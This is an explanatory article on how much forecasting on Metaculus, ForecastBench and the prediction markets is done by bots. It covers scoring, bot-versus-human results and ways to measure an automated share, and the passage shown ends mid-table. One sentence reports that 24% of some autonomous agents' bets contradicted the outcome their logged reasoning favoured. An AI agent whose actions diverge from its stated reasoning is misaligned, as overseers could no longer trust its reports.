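# Measuring how much of the forecasting on prediction platforms is done by machines

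## Forecasting platforms and who forecasts on them

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect probabilities for future events and compare them with what happens. Some run forecasting tournaments, in which entrants give a probability for each event and the organiser scores the forecasts once the outcome is known. Others are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. The events include elections, petrol prices, company filings and football matches.

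Nearly all entrants in tournaments used to be people. Many are now bots, which are accounts whose forecasts or trades come from software without a human deciding each one. Others are hybrids, people or teams who combine their own judgement with AI work on the same question.

### From an open question to a score

A usable forecasting question needs an objective answer by a known date and a source that settles it. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as an example of a weak question and suggests asking instead whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record. Questions on the platform Metaculus therefore come with a paragraph of background, the exact criteria for a Yes, and some fine print. One question that Metaculus put to bots in the spring of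 2026 was "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" (Anthropic is the AI company that makes Claude, and the designation is a US government label for a supplier it considers a security risk.)

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a new question in that tournament opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. Bots submitted their probabilities through an API, which lets programs exchange data with the site. When the date arrived, the answer to the example question was Yes, and Metaculus could score everyone who had forecast on it. Metaculus annulled 30 of the tournament's 327 questions and scored the other 297.

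Human forecasters get more time than bots. Metaculus selects Pro forecasters for their strong records and pays them to serve as a human benchmark. A team of ten had three days for each question they shared with the bots. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events, Metaculus posts a few questions every Friday and opens them three days later to give forecasters time to prepare.

Suppose three entrants had given the Anthropic question probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%. Each entrant's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The score is 0 for full certainty in the right answer and negative for anything less. It would be minus infinity for full certainty in the wrong answer, which is one reason Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. To calculate an entrant's peer score, Metaculus subtracts the average log score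 of the other entrants from the entrant's own log score and multiplies the difference by 100.

| Forecast | Log score | Average log score of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.511 | −0.164 | −34.7 |
| 80% | −0.223 | −0.308 | +8.5 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −0.367 | +26.2 |

Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out, because any difference between two entrants raises one's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. A peer score therefore measures an entrant relative to the other entrants, and the same forecast scores higher against weak opponents than against strong ones.

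If the answer had been No, the entrant at 60% would have scored +104, the one at 80% zero, and the one at 90% −104. The steep penalty for a confident mistake discourages exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability is 80% expects a log score of −0.50 from entering 80% and −0.54 from entering 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters get their best expected score by entering what they believe.

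On the main Metaculus site, a forecast stands until its owner changes it, and the score is an average over the whole period that the question was meant to stay open, with zero for any time before the first forecast. A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one set moment. If the entrant at 60% moved up to 90% halfway through the period and the other two kept their forecasts, that entrant's time-averaged peer score would be −14.4, and their spot peer score at closing would be +5.9.

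Bot tournaments use the spot score at closing, and with a window of ninety minutes there is little to average. Human contests sometimes also score forecasts at a single moment, even though their questions stay open much longer. For the contest in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, Metaculus ranked entrants only on a snapshot of all standing forecasts taken late on January 17, although the questions ran through the year. Entrants could keep updating their forecasts until December, but those updates would not affect the contest ranking.

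Platforms also publish a crowd forecast, which combines their entrants' forecasts into one. Metaculus's version, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It tends to beat most of the people whose forecasts go into it, because their errors partly cancel. Metaculus puts the Community Prediction's average peer score at 14.8, high enough to rank in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Copying it would be an easy way to get a decent score, and Metaculus hides it at first on many tournament questions.

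However, larger pools are not always better. When Metaculus combined the bots of spring 2026 into teams of different sizes, teams of two to ten performed about equally well and teams of thirty or more did clearly worse. Readers also can't tell from a crowd forecast whether people or bots produced it, because replacing a person's forecast of 80% with a bot's forecast of 80% leaves the published number unchanged.

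### From trades to a probability

A prediction market's forecast comes from trades. Suppose an exchange had listed the Anthropic question as a contract that pays $1 for a Yes and nothing for a No, and the contract was trading at 70 cents. The person who thinks a Yes is 80% likely would buy, because they expect the contract to pay 80 cents on average. The person at 90% would also buy, and the person at 60% would sell. With more buying than selling, the price rises, and once it passes 80 cents, the person at 80% would want to sell too.

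The price depends on how much money each trader puts in. If the trader at 90% puts in $10,000 and the other two put in $100 each, the price will end near 90 cents, while the median of the three opinions is still 80%. A market price in effect weights opinions by money. It is also only roughly a probability, because fees and the cost of tying up cash until the contract pays out leave small gaps that traders don't find worth closing.

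Tournaments are free to enter; the general competition rules of Metaculus require no purchase, fee or payment. On an exchange, traders lose money when they are wrong. A tournament stores each forecast with its account and time, while an exchange stores orders and trades and never requires traders to state a probability.

### People, bots and people with bots

Ben Shindel, who forecasts on Metaculus as benshindel, is a good example of a human entrant. He finished in the top ten of the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces an August 20 leaderboard for the summer edition, on which he was second and laertes, an account tagged as a bot, was first.

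GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, counts as fully automated. The rules of Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* forbid any human in the loop and require each bot to post its reasoning in a comment with every forecast. The bot's maker may still rewrite its prompts or switch to a newer model mid-season, and the forecasts that follow also count as automated.

Hybrids are harder to identify, because a person who consulted a model first looks like any other person on a leaderboard. Alexander describes something close to a hybrid in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked two commercial AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander still had hope for a treaty, because he judged that the question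 was not the kind that such systems handle well. If he had then entered his own number on Metaculus, it would have been a hybrid forecast, because machines did the research and produced a first probability, and a person decided how far to trust them.

Most of today's bots are programs built around a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The simplest bots in the spring tournament were the ones Metaculus ran to compare models. Each of these first searches the internet for news on the question, usually through a service called AskNews. It then inserts the question, the background, the resolution criteria, a summary of the news and the date into a prompt of about thirty lines. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that leads to No, a scenario that leads to Yes, and finally a probability.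 It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The bot runs the prompt five times, combines the answers and submits the result.

More elaborate bots add to each step. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2 runs several research services in parallel and gives a model screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve the question. The maker also reports that it checks each forecast against the platform's rules before submitting it. Other makers query models from different companies and take the median of their forecasts. Some then correct the result with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust new probabilities. In Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a similar correction improved the bots' Brier score (the average squared error of a forecast, where lower is better) by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

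This is faster and cheaper than human forecasting. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, it started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes. After five minutes it returned 7%, with 212 sources, for $8 in credits. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of skilled human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At prices like these, a bot can answer every question on a site, which few people have time to do.

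### Where they meet

Metaculus has the best public record of bots because it runs contests specifically for them. In February 2026 it relaunched the series, previously called AI Benchmarking, as FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026). The programme has a leaderboard of AI models that all receive the same prompt, bot tournaments that outside developers can enter, and human baselines from the Pro forecasters and the wider Metaculus community (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). The main bot tournament runs for about four months, three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions each time. A smaller one, MiniBench, starts every two weeks. The Metaculus Cup runs alongside these tournaments and ranks people and bots on the same leaderboard.

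ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a benchmark with no prize contest. *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026), a post by the AI company Lightning Rod, says the benchmark asks about events that have not happened yet and scores each forecaster as the outcomes come in. A forum post, *The Copier Line*, counts 527 forecasters on it and notes that they see the current market price on market questions. A model can therefore do well on those questions by repeating the price that traders set.

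Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, and Polymarket, which settles its trades in cryptocurrency, are prediction markets where both people and bots trade with real money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch bets on Kalshi wherever its system's probability differs enough from the price, with a portfolio that started at $100,000. On Polymarket, Stair AI (2026), a company that sells auditing tools for AI agents, had 56 autonomous agents bet through all 39 days of the football World Cup. By the company's own count, 24% of the bets went against the outcome that the agent's logged reasoning favoured, so even a bot's trades don't always reflect its forecasts. These cases are public only because the operators chose to disclose them.

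Growth is clearest in the bot tournaments, where the number of participating bots rose from 44 in the last quarter of 2024 to 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 134 that autumn and 173 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports 274 for the summer.

Metaculus's own bots account for part of the rise. Of the 173 bots in spring 2026, 111 came from outside, though the same results also mention 65 in-house bots, which would make the total 176. In late 2024 Metaculus ran only four bots of its own. If the 44 bots counted then include those four, outside entries rose from 40 to 111, a little under threefold, while the total nearly quadrupled. Most of the in-house bots differ only in the model they call or the search service they use, which suggests that adding an account takes little work.

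These counts also can't be turned into a share, because the tournaments they come from are closed to ordinary human entrants. Elsewhere, people and bots are increasingly forecasting together. AI agents can enter and win prizes in the 2027 contest that Metaculus hosts with Astral Codex Ten, and Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question. Metaculus has also released a tool called Autocast. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, says it will produce a forecast on any question a user types in. People may well submit some of those forecasts under their own names.

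## Why measure a share of the work instead of a contest with humans

The usual way to measure AI progress in forecasting is a contest in which AI systems and human forecasters answer the same questions and the organiser checks which side was more accurate. The people clearly won most of these contests until the middle of 2025, and the results have been very close since. But a contest doesn't measure how much of the forecasting machines do, and that share doesn't necessarily rise with their accuracy.

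### How Metaculus runs the comparison

In its Pro comparisons, Metaculus also gives about a hundred of the bot tournament's questions to ten Pro forecasters. In spring 2026 it sampled 100 at random from the weekly lists, then dropped one that had no clear answer, leaving 99. The Pros had three days for each question and worked in a private tournament where they could see each other's forecasts and talk in the comments. Bots got each question in the last hour and a half of those three days and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts or comments, so they couldn't copy them.

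Metaculus picks the bot team using only the questions that the Pros did not get. It adds up each bot's spot peer scores on those questions and takes the top ten. If it used the shared questions, it would favour bots that were lucky on them, and the bot team would look better than it is.

Each team then gets a single forecast per question. For a yes-or-no question, this is the median of the members' probabilities. For a numeric question, Metaculus averages the members' probability distributions. The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome:

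score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Suppose the bot team forecasts 70% and the Pro team forecasts 80%. If the answer is Yes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or −13.4. If the answer is No, to which the teams gave 30% and 20%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or +40.5. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

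Metaculus averages the scores over all the shared questions and runs a t-test, which compares the average with how much the scores vary from question to question. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the teams were equal.

### The scores since 2024

| Season | Bots in the team | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
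| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, on a geometric average. If the Pros gave the right answer 80%, for example, a score of −20 would correspond to the bots giving it 65.5%, and a score of −1.25 to 79%.

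The p-values in Metaculus's reports are not all comparable. The 2025 and 2026 reports emphasise one-sided tests, which check only for a Pro advantage and give half the two-sided value. The published figure for spring 2026 is 0.247. The same test would give about 0.04 for the last quarter of 2024, so the Pros' lead would have counted as significant in that season too. The bot team that season was also a single bot, because Metaculus had not yet fixed the team size at ten.

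The bots' scores showed no clear trend in the first four seasons. They got worse in 2025, but the intervals overlap so much that Metaculus thought the true value could have been around −15 all along. Metaculus also suggested reasons why the bots might really have fallen further behind. Multiple-choice and numeric questions were new in 2025, and the bots did very badly on multiple choice, scoring −37.5 in the first quarter, according to Metaculus, and −32.9 in the second. The Pros had also had time to practise as a team, and their AI research tools had improved. The Pros Metaculus asked said the teamwork had helped more than the tools.

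The improvement by spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to chance, because its interval doesn't overlap with the one from Q2 2025. The series has no Pro comparison for autumn 2025, so it can't show whether the improvement was gradual.

How close the teams now are depends on the measure. In the Metaculus results, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, the Pros would win that many less than 1% of the time. But the Pros were usually only a little better, and the bots' wins were often larger than their losses, so the average difference in logarithmic score was close to zero. A reader who cares about how often each team was closer to the truth would still call it a win for the Pros.

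Contests also become less informative as bots and humans get closer in skill. The width of the spring interval suggests that scores on individual questions typically fell about 18 points from the average. If the true gap is 1.25 points and that spread stays the same, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions before the interval excluded zero. At a hundred questions per season and three seasons a year, that would take more than two and a half years, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

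A contest can show very well where a forecaster goes wrong, which a count of the forecasts bots submit can't do. In Q3 2024, Metaculus found that events the bot team gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. On average, the bots' forecasts were 21 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 36 points for the Pros. The bots also struggled to answer logically related questions consistently. Metaculus asked for the chance that the value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion, the chance that it would exceed $2 trillion, and the chance that it would end up between the two. The last two probabilities should add up to the first, but the bot team's added up to 1.24 times the first on average, and the Pros' to 1.02 times.

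### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute therefore couldn't rule out equal accuracy, but this doesn't show that the systems are equal, because a small or noisy sample can produce high p-values even when accuracy differs.

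Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and the other half come from prediction platforms. By May, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the data questions. In July, Cassi's system ranked above them on the platform questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement because they are often about novel, one-off events.

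ForecastBench's comparison is in one respect much weaker than Metaculus's, because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. According to *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters forecast once, on July 21, 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. AI systems have answered up to 3,076 others. To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's squared error on each question from the forecaster's. The superforecasters' squared errors were on average 0.0173 smaller than the market's (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and those of Cassi, an AI system, were 0.0220 smaller (0.0055 to 0.0403). The two intervals overlap for most of their length.

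Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair.

The institute warns that its comparison grows less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin", but that statement is no longer true after spring 2026.

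The Metaculus Cup that ended on September 5, 2026 was the first won by an AI. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It finished ahead of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

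A single Cup is weak evidence about skill because it has only about fifty questions and luck matters a lot. Midway through the summer, Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, called the recent tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions. The people who enter also aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

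Rankings also depend on who else takes part. Metaculus (2026) entered a simple bot of its own in the spring Cup, and it placed 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

### What the contest framing assumes

There is an objection to this whole way of measuring progress, and it would apply even to a perfectly run contest. People who follow the contests often seem to reason like this:

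1. Humans are currently better than AI at forecasting.
2. As long as that is true, AI is useless for forecasting.
3. At some point, AI will become better than humans.
4. From then on, humans will be useless for forecasting.

A contest can test the first and third claims. The objection is that the second and fourth are wrong, because forecasting involves many skills. Some are easy to automate, and many others are progressively harder. People and machines can share the work for a long time between the first useful tool and the last automated task.

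On one view, it makes more sense to break forecasting into smaller pieces and ask where AI can help with or take over each one than to ask whether AI is better than humans. Programmers can use AI for some parts of a project and write other parts themselves, so "Is AI better than humans at writing code?" is a strange question to organise one's thinking around. Similarly, cars that help their drivers stay in lane or brake are useful long before any car can do without a driver everywhere.

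The evidence against the second claim is strong. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. That model is older than the bot series, and the Pros did better than the bots in its first four seasons. So AI was already useful to forecasters at a time when the best of them would have beaten it.

The fourth claim is harder to judge because bots have only just started winning. So far, people still have a role. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. Good Judgment uses AI from question writing to reports but keeps people involved in all its client work. The contests also barely cover some kinds of forecasting. Astral Codex Ten accepts that AI now equals or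 beats top humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts ("if this party wins, what happens to the economy?") and long-term forecasts among the open problems. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts.

The overlap may not last. The bot team went from −20 to near parity in less than a year. The comparison with driving may also be too reassuring, because a car has to handle rare situations safely before its owner can stop watching the road, while a bot that makes a bad forecast usually just loses points or money. Dan Schwarz, a cofounder of FutureSearch, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that his company's superforecaster knows the systems will surpass him and that his job isn't secure in the medium term.

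### What a share would pick up

If people and AI share the work of forecasting for a long period, a measure should capture that mix. Contests don't capture it well because they have only two sides and count a person who uses AI as human.

Suppose 100 people forecast on a platform without AI, and the bots trail them by 10 points. The next season, 60 of the people start using AI for research, which raises the human side's score by 5 points. If the bots' score stays the same, they now trail by 15. Anyone following only the contest would conclude that AI had fallen further behind, even though most of the people had started using it. A count that separates people, bots and hybrids would show that the number of people working without AI had dropped from 100 to 40. Something like this may have happened to a small degree in 2025, since Metaculus gave better AI tools as one possible explanation for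 the Pros' growing lead that year.

Machines' share of the forecasting can also keep changing after bots beat the best humans every season. Another win would then add little information, but machines could still be doing 5% of the forecasting or 95%. Adoption is continuing outside the tournaments. According to Hürriyet Daily News, hedge funds are currently the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and Mantic has worked for a large American company and the British government. Preseen's cofounder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate Kalshi and Polymarket soon. He sells such a system, so his prediction deserves some caution, but testing it requires measuring machines' share, which a contest can't do.

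Measuring a share only works if someone can tell which forecasts are hybrid. If a platform labels accounts only as people or bots, a share calculated from those labels misses hybrid forecasts, just as a contest does.

### What else moves a share

The main argument against measuring shares is that they depend on things other than skill, such as cost. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000, which would buy at least 1,250 forecasts at the $8 that Alexander paid FutureSearch. A client who split a budget equally between superforecasters and FutureSearch would get 99.9% of their forecasts from machines, even if they trusted both equally.

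Speed can also give an AI a huge share of the bets on prediction markets, even if none of its bets is better than a skilled person's. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that a skilled person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

The bots' share of entrants also depends on how many people take part. Metaculus reports 539 humans in the autumn 2025 Cup and 1,130 in spring 2026. If the number of bots had been the same in both seasons, their share would have roughly halved.

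Rules can matter even more. Bots took first and second place in the summer 2026 Cup but won none of the $5,000 in prizes because only humans were eligible. If Metaculus made bots eligible next time, their share of the winnings could rise from zero even if their forecasts didn't improve.

Finally, a share counts bad forecasts along with good ones. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters it tested on ForecastBench did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. Without the price, the Forecasting Research Institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index, barely above the 50 that always answering 50% would earn. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it unchanged. Running more copies of these models would raise the automated share without adding any information beyond the market price.

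Two invented platforms show how far share and accuracy can diverge. The table uses the Brier score, where lower is better.

| | Forecasts by people | Forecasts by bots | Automated share | People's Brier score | Bots' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A, year 1 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Platform A, year 2 | 800 | 2,000 | 71% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Platform B, year 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
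| Platform B, year 2 | 500 | 100 | 17% | 0.18 | 0.14 |

On Platform A, the original bots are slightly better than the people. In the second year, hobbyists add 1,800 forecasts from cheap bots with a Brier score of 0.24. The automated share of forecasts more than triples, and the average bot goes from slightly better than the people to clearly worse.

Platform B starts with 100 forecasts from good bots, which score 0.14, and 400 from poor bots, which score 0.24. The operator then introduces a fee, and the makers of the poor bots leave. The automated share of forecasts falls by two thirds, but the average bot, which used to forecast worse than the people, now forecasts better than they do.

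No individual bot improved or got worse on either platform, so a contest like Metaculus's, which picks out the best bots first, would show no change. It would be wrong to interpret the rising share on Platform A as AI progress or the falling share on Platform B as a setback.

### Which question each one answers

The Pro comparison tests whether a team of the best bots assigns more probability to what happens than a team of ten Pros does, on short-term questions where neither side can copy the other's forecasts. ForecastBench compares machines with humans more loosely, by testing whether today's systems do as well against the market as superforecasters did in 2024. The Metaculus Cup shows who scored the most points in one season among those who chose to enter.

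An automated share is the fraction of forecasting done by software on a given platform over a given period, measured by some stated quantity, such as the number of forecasts. A platform needs this measure to know whether its crowd forecast still comes mainly from people, because a bot's accuracy doesn't show that. A company deciding whether to rely on a bot needs a contest instead, preferably with questions like its own. The final ranking of the summer 2026 Cup shows that a bot won, but working out how much of the season's forecasting bots did would require the number of forecasts from each account and a reliable way to tell which accounts were bots.

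## Choosing what to count as forecasting work

The automated share of a platform's forecasting depends on which quantity is counted, and the shares for different quantities can differ greatly. This is true even if the platform has a complete record of its forecasts and a correct label on every account.

Suppose a platform has 100 accounts, of which 80 belong to people who make 10 forecasts each, 15 to bots that make 200 each, and 5 to hybrids that make 40 each. People make 800 of the 4,000 forecasts, bots make 3,000 and hybrids make 200. Bots therefore hold 15% of the accounts and make 75% of the forecasts. If the platform leaves bots out of its crowd forecast, which is the number most visitors come to see, their share of that forecast is 0%.

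### The general formula

All of these shares come from the same formula:

automated share = sum of (weight × degree of automation) ÷ sum of weights

Both sums run over every forecast made on the platform in the period. The degree of automation is 0 for a forecast a person made alone, 1 for a bot's forecast, and between 0 and 1 for a hybrid forecast. The weight is how much the forecast counts.

If every forecast has a weight of 1, the result is the share of forecasts. To count accounts instead, each account gets a weight of 1, divided equally among its forecasts. A forecast then weighs 1/10 if it came from a person, 1/200 from a bot and 1/40 from a hybrid, and the 15 bots together account for 15 out of a total weight of 100.

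How automated a hybrid forecast is is a matter of judgement. Someone who reads an AI's research but ignores its probability has automated less of the work than someone who takes the AI's probability and moves it by a point. A convenient default is to count hybrids as half automated, which raises the automated share of forecasts from 75% to 77.5% and the automated share of accounts from 15% to 17.5%.

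It's safer to publish the extremes as well. If hybrids count as 0, the mach share of forecasts is 75%, and if they count as 1, it is 80%. The range is narrow because hybrids make only 5% of the forecasts. If the other 80 people had all consulted a model too, the range would be 75% to 100%, and a single figure would mean very little.

### Accounts and forecasts

Counting accounts is a good way to measure adoption and requires only a list of participants, but it gives every account equal weight, regardless of how much it forecasts. According to Metaculus, one account in the spring 2026 bot tournament, GreeneiBot2, forecast on 288 of the 297 scored questions, while two others, winstonBot and futuresearch, forecast on 137 and 51.

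One maker can also run several bots. Preseen had two in that tournament's top ten, and Metaculus ran dozens that all used the same prompt. If six makers ran the 15 bots on the invented platform, bots would be 15% of accounts, but their makers would be 6.6% of operators (6 of 91). Someone studying how many developers have taken up AI forecasting should count operators.

A count of forecasts measures activity. It suits a researcher who uses a platform's data to study human judgement and needs to know how much of the data came from people, or an organiser who wants to know where most entries come from.

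It is difficult to decide what counts as one forecast. If the 15 invented bots ran their prompts five times per question, as Metaculus's own bots do, and every run counted, they would have made 15,000 of 16,000 forecasts, or 94%. The choice also matters for updates, because a bot that reruns every morning on a question open for three months would make about 90 submissions, while a person might make two.

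A sensible rule is to count each account once per question, using the forecast that stands at the time of scoring. The invented platform follows this rule, so a bot with 200 forecasts has answered 200 questions.

### Questions covered

Suppose the platform posted 200 questions, and the bots answered all of them while the people and hybrids answered only the same 100 popular ones. Each popular question would then have 25 forecasts on average: 15 from bots, 8 from people and 2 from hybrids. Each of the other questions would have 15 forecasts, all from bots.

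Questions count equally if each has a weight of 1, divided among its forecasts. The bots' share is 60% on the popular questions and 100% on the others, which averages to 80%. This is higher than their 75% share of all forecasts because the unpopular questions attract fewer forecasts and so count for less when every forecast has the same weight.

It's often more useful to know how many questions would have no forecast without bots, which here is half. In the spring tournament, two thirds of the scored questions had forecasts from bots but none from Pros. That fraction results from Metaculus's design and its budget for Pros, so it doesn't show how many questions people could cover. On an open platform where people choose which questions to forecast, the same statistic would show where bots fill gaps that people leave.

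Questions also overlap. In 2024 Metaculus posted separate questions on whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before the end of the year. A forecaster who has worked out whether the strain will spread has done a large part of the work for all 15.

For cases like this, Metaculus proposed counting related questions for less when scoring its bot tournaments. A hundred identical questions get a weight of 1/100 each, so that together they count as one. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question gets

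weight = log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

Three related questions are weighted 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. Sixty-four questions on which college basketball team will win a championship count as about six.

Metaculus designed these weights to stop a single lucky guess from counting many times, but they also work for measuring coverage. If the 100 questions that only bots answered were 50 pairs of duplicates, their total weight would be 50, and the share of the platform that depends on bots would fall from a half to a third. Metaculus acknowledges that reasonable people might disagree about the weights. In its 2024 data, only about 40% of questions had a full weight of 1, so the adjustment can matter a lot.

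### Influence on the crowd forecast

Someone who worries that machines are shaping public expectations should care most about the crowd forecast that a platform publishes. They could weight each individual forecast by how much it moves the crowd forecast.

On Metaculus this weight is normally zero for bots. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site leaves bots out of all its combined forecasts by default, and "Include Bots" appears in the sidebar where it makes an exception. On an ordinary question, bots therefore don't directly move the Community Prediction, however many of them forecast.

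But the automated share isn't necessarily zero, because hybrids count as people. On the invented platform's popular questions, the crowd forecast would combine eight people and two hybrids. Counting each hybrid as half automated gives an automated share of 10%. People may also change their minds after reading a bot's reasoning, and no weighting of the bot's own forecast would capture that influence.

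Where a platform does include bots, their influence isn't proportional to their number. Suppose that on one question all eight people forecast 60%, both hybrids forecast 65%, and every bot forecasts 80%. With a simple median, the crowd forecast depends on the number of bots like this:

| Bots included | Bots as a share of the forecasts | Crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 33% | 60% |
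| 9 | 47% | 65% |
| 15 | 60% | 80% |

Five bots that make a third of the forecasts have no effect on the crowd forecast, but fifteen bots determine it when they make 60% of the forecasts. The only reliable way to measure the bots' influence is to recompute the crowd forecast without them and see how far it moves. This requires access to every individual forecast.

Metaculus's real formula would probably give bots even more weight if it included them, because it weights recent forecasts more heavily. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless its owner renews it, and stops counting it towards the crowd forecast. Bots can renew their forecasts on a schedule, while people forget to. The bots' influence could therefore grow while a question is open, even if no new bots joined.

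### Money spent

One proposal for measuring automation across a field is to look at the best way to divide a project's budget, say $1,000, between people and AI. In the field's human period, spending all of it on human labour gives the best result. In its AI period, the best choice is to spend all of it on AI, and moving even a dollar to people would make the result worse. In the "cyborg period" between them, the best budget includes both, and neither would drop to zero even if its price changed tenfold.

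The cost share is the fraction of a field's spending that goes to AI. The proposal is to estimate it for fields such as quantitative trading, programming and advertising, and track it over time.

It can be worked out for the invented platform with a few assumptions about prices. In a survey of bot makers from the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus found that the top 15 prizewinners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the bottom half. Suppose the invented bots cost $1.40 per forecast, a person needs half an hour, a hybrid needs a quarter of an hour plus $1.40 of AI, and an hour of human time is worth $40.

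| | Forecasts | AI spending | Value of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | $0 | $16,000 |
| Bots | 3,000 | $4,200 | $0 |
| Hybrids | 200 | $280 | $2,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | $4,480 | $18,000 |

AI accounts for 20% of the $22,480 spent, although bots make 75% of the forecasts. Measuring spending avoids having to assign hybrids an arbitrary degree of automation, because their spending is already divided into spending on AI and spending on human time.

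The main weakness of this measure is that it depends heavily on prices. If AI cost $0.50 per forecast, its cost share would be 8%. At the $8 that Alexander paid for a single FutureSearch forecast, it would be 59%, although the forecasts would be the same at either price. When AI gets cheaper, its cost share can fall even while machines take over more of the work, so anyone who publishes a cost share should include the prices used to calculate it.

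Most people on a site like Metaculus forecast as a hobby, so unpaid work is also a problem for measuring cost. If only actual payments counted, AI's share of the invented platform's costs would be 100%, because all of its people are volunteers. Assigning their time an hourly value avoids this, but AI's share then depends on the value chosen. At $20 an hour instead of $40, it would be 33%.

Bots also take human time to build. At $40 an hour, the time Jeffrey Liang put into his Cup-winning bot could be worth almost $6,000, or about three quarters of the bot's total cost. So human labor can make up most of the cost of even a fully automated forecaster, at least in its first season. Whether to include that time depends on whether building a bot counts as forecasting work.

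The proposal defines the three periods by the best way to spend a budget, but accounts only record how people spent it. A company that keeps paying for human forecasts out of habit would look as if it were still in the human period.

### Accuracy added

None of these weights depends on how accurate the forecasts are. To measure how much bots improve the crowd forecast, a platform has to wait for the outcomes and then compare the crowd forecast's accuracy with and without the bots.

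Suppose the invented platform tries this on its popular questions, leaving out the hybrids to keep things simple. The average squared errors are:

| Forecasts used | Average squared error |
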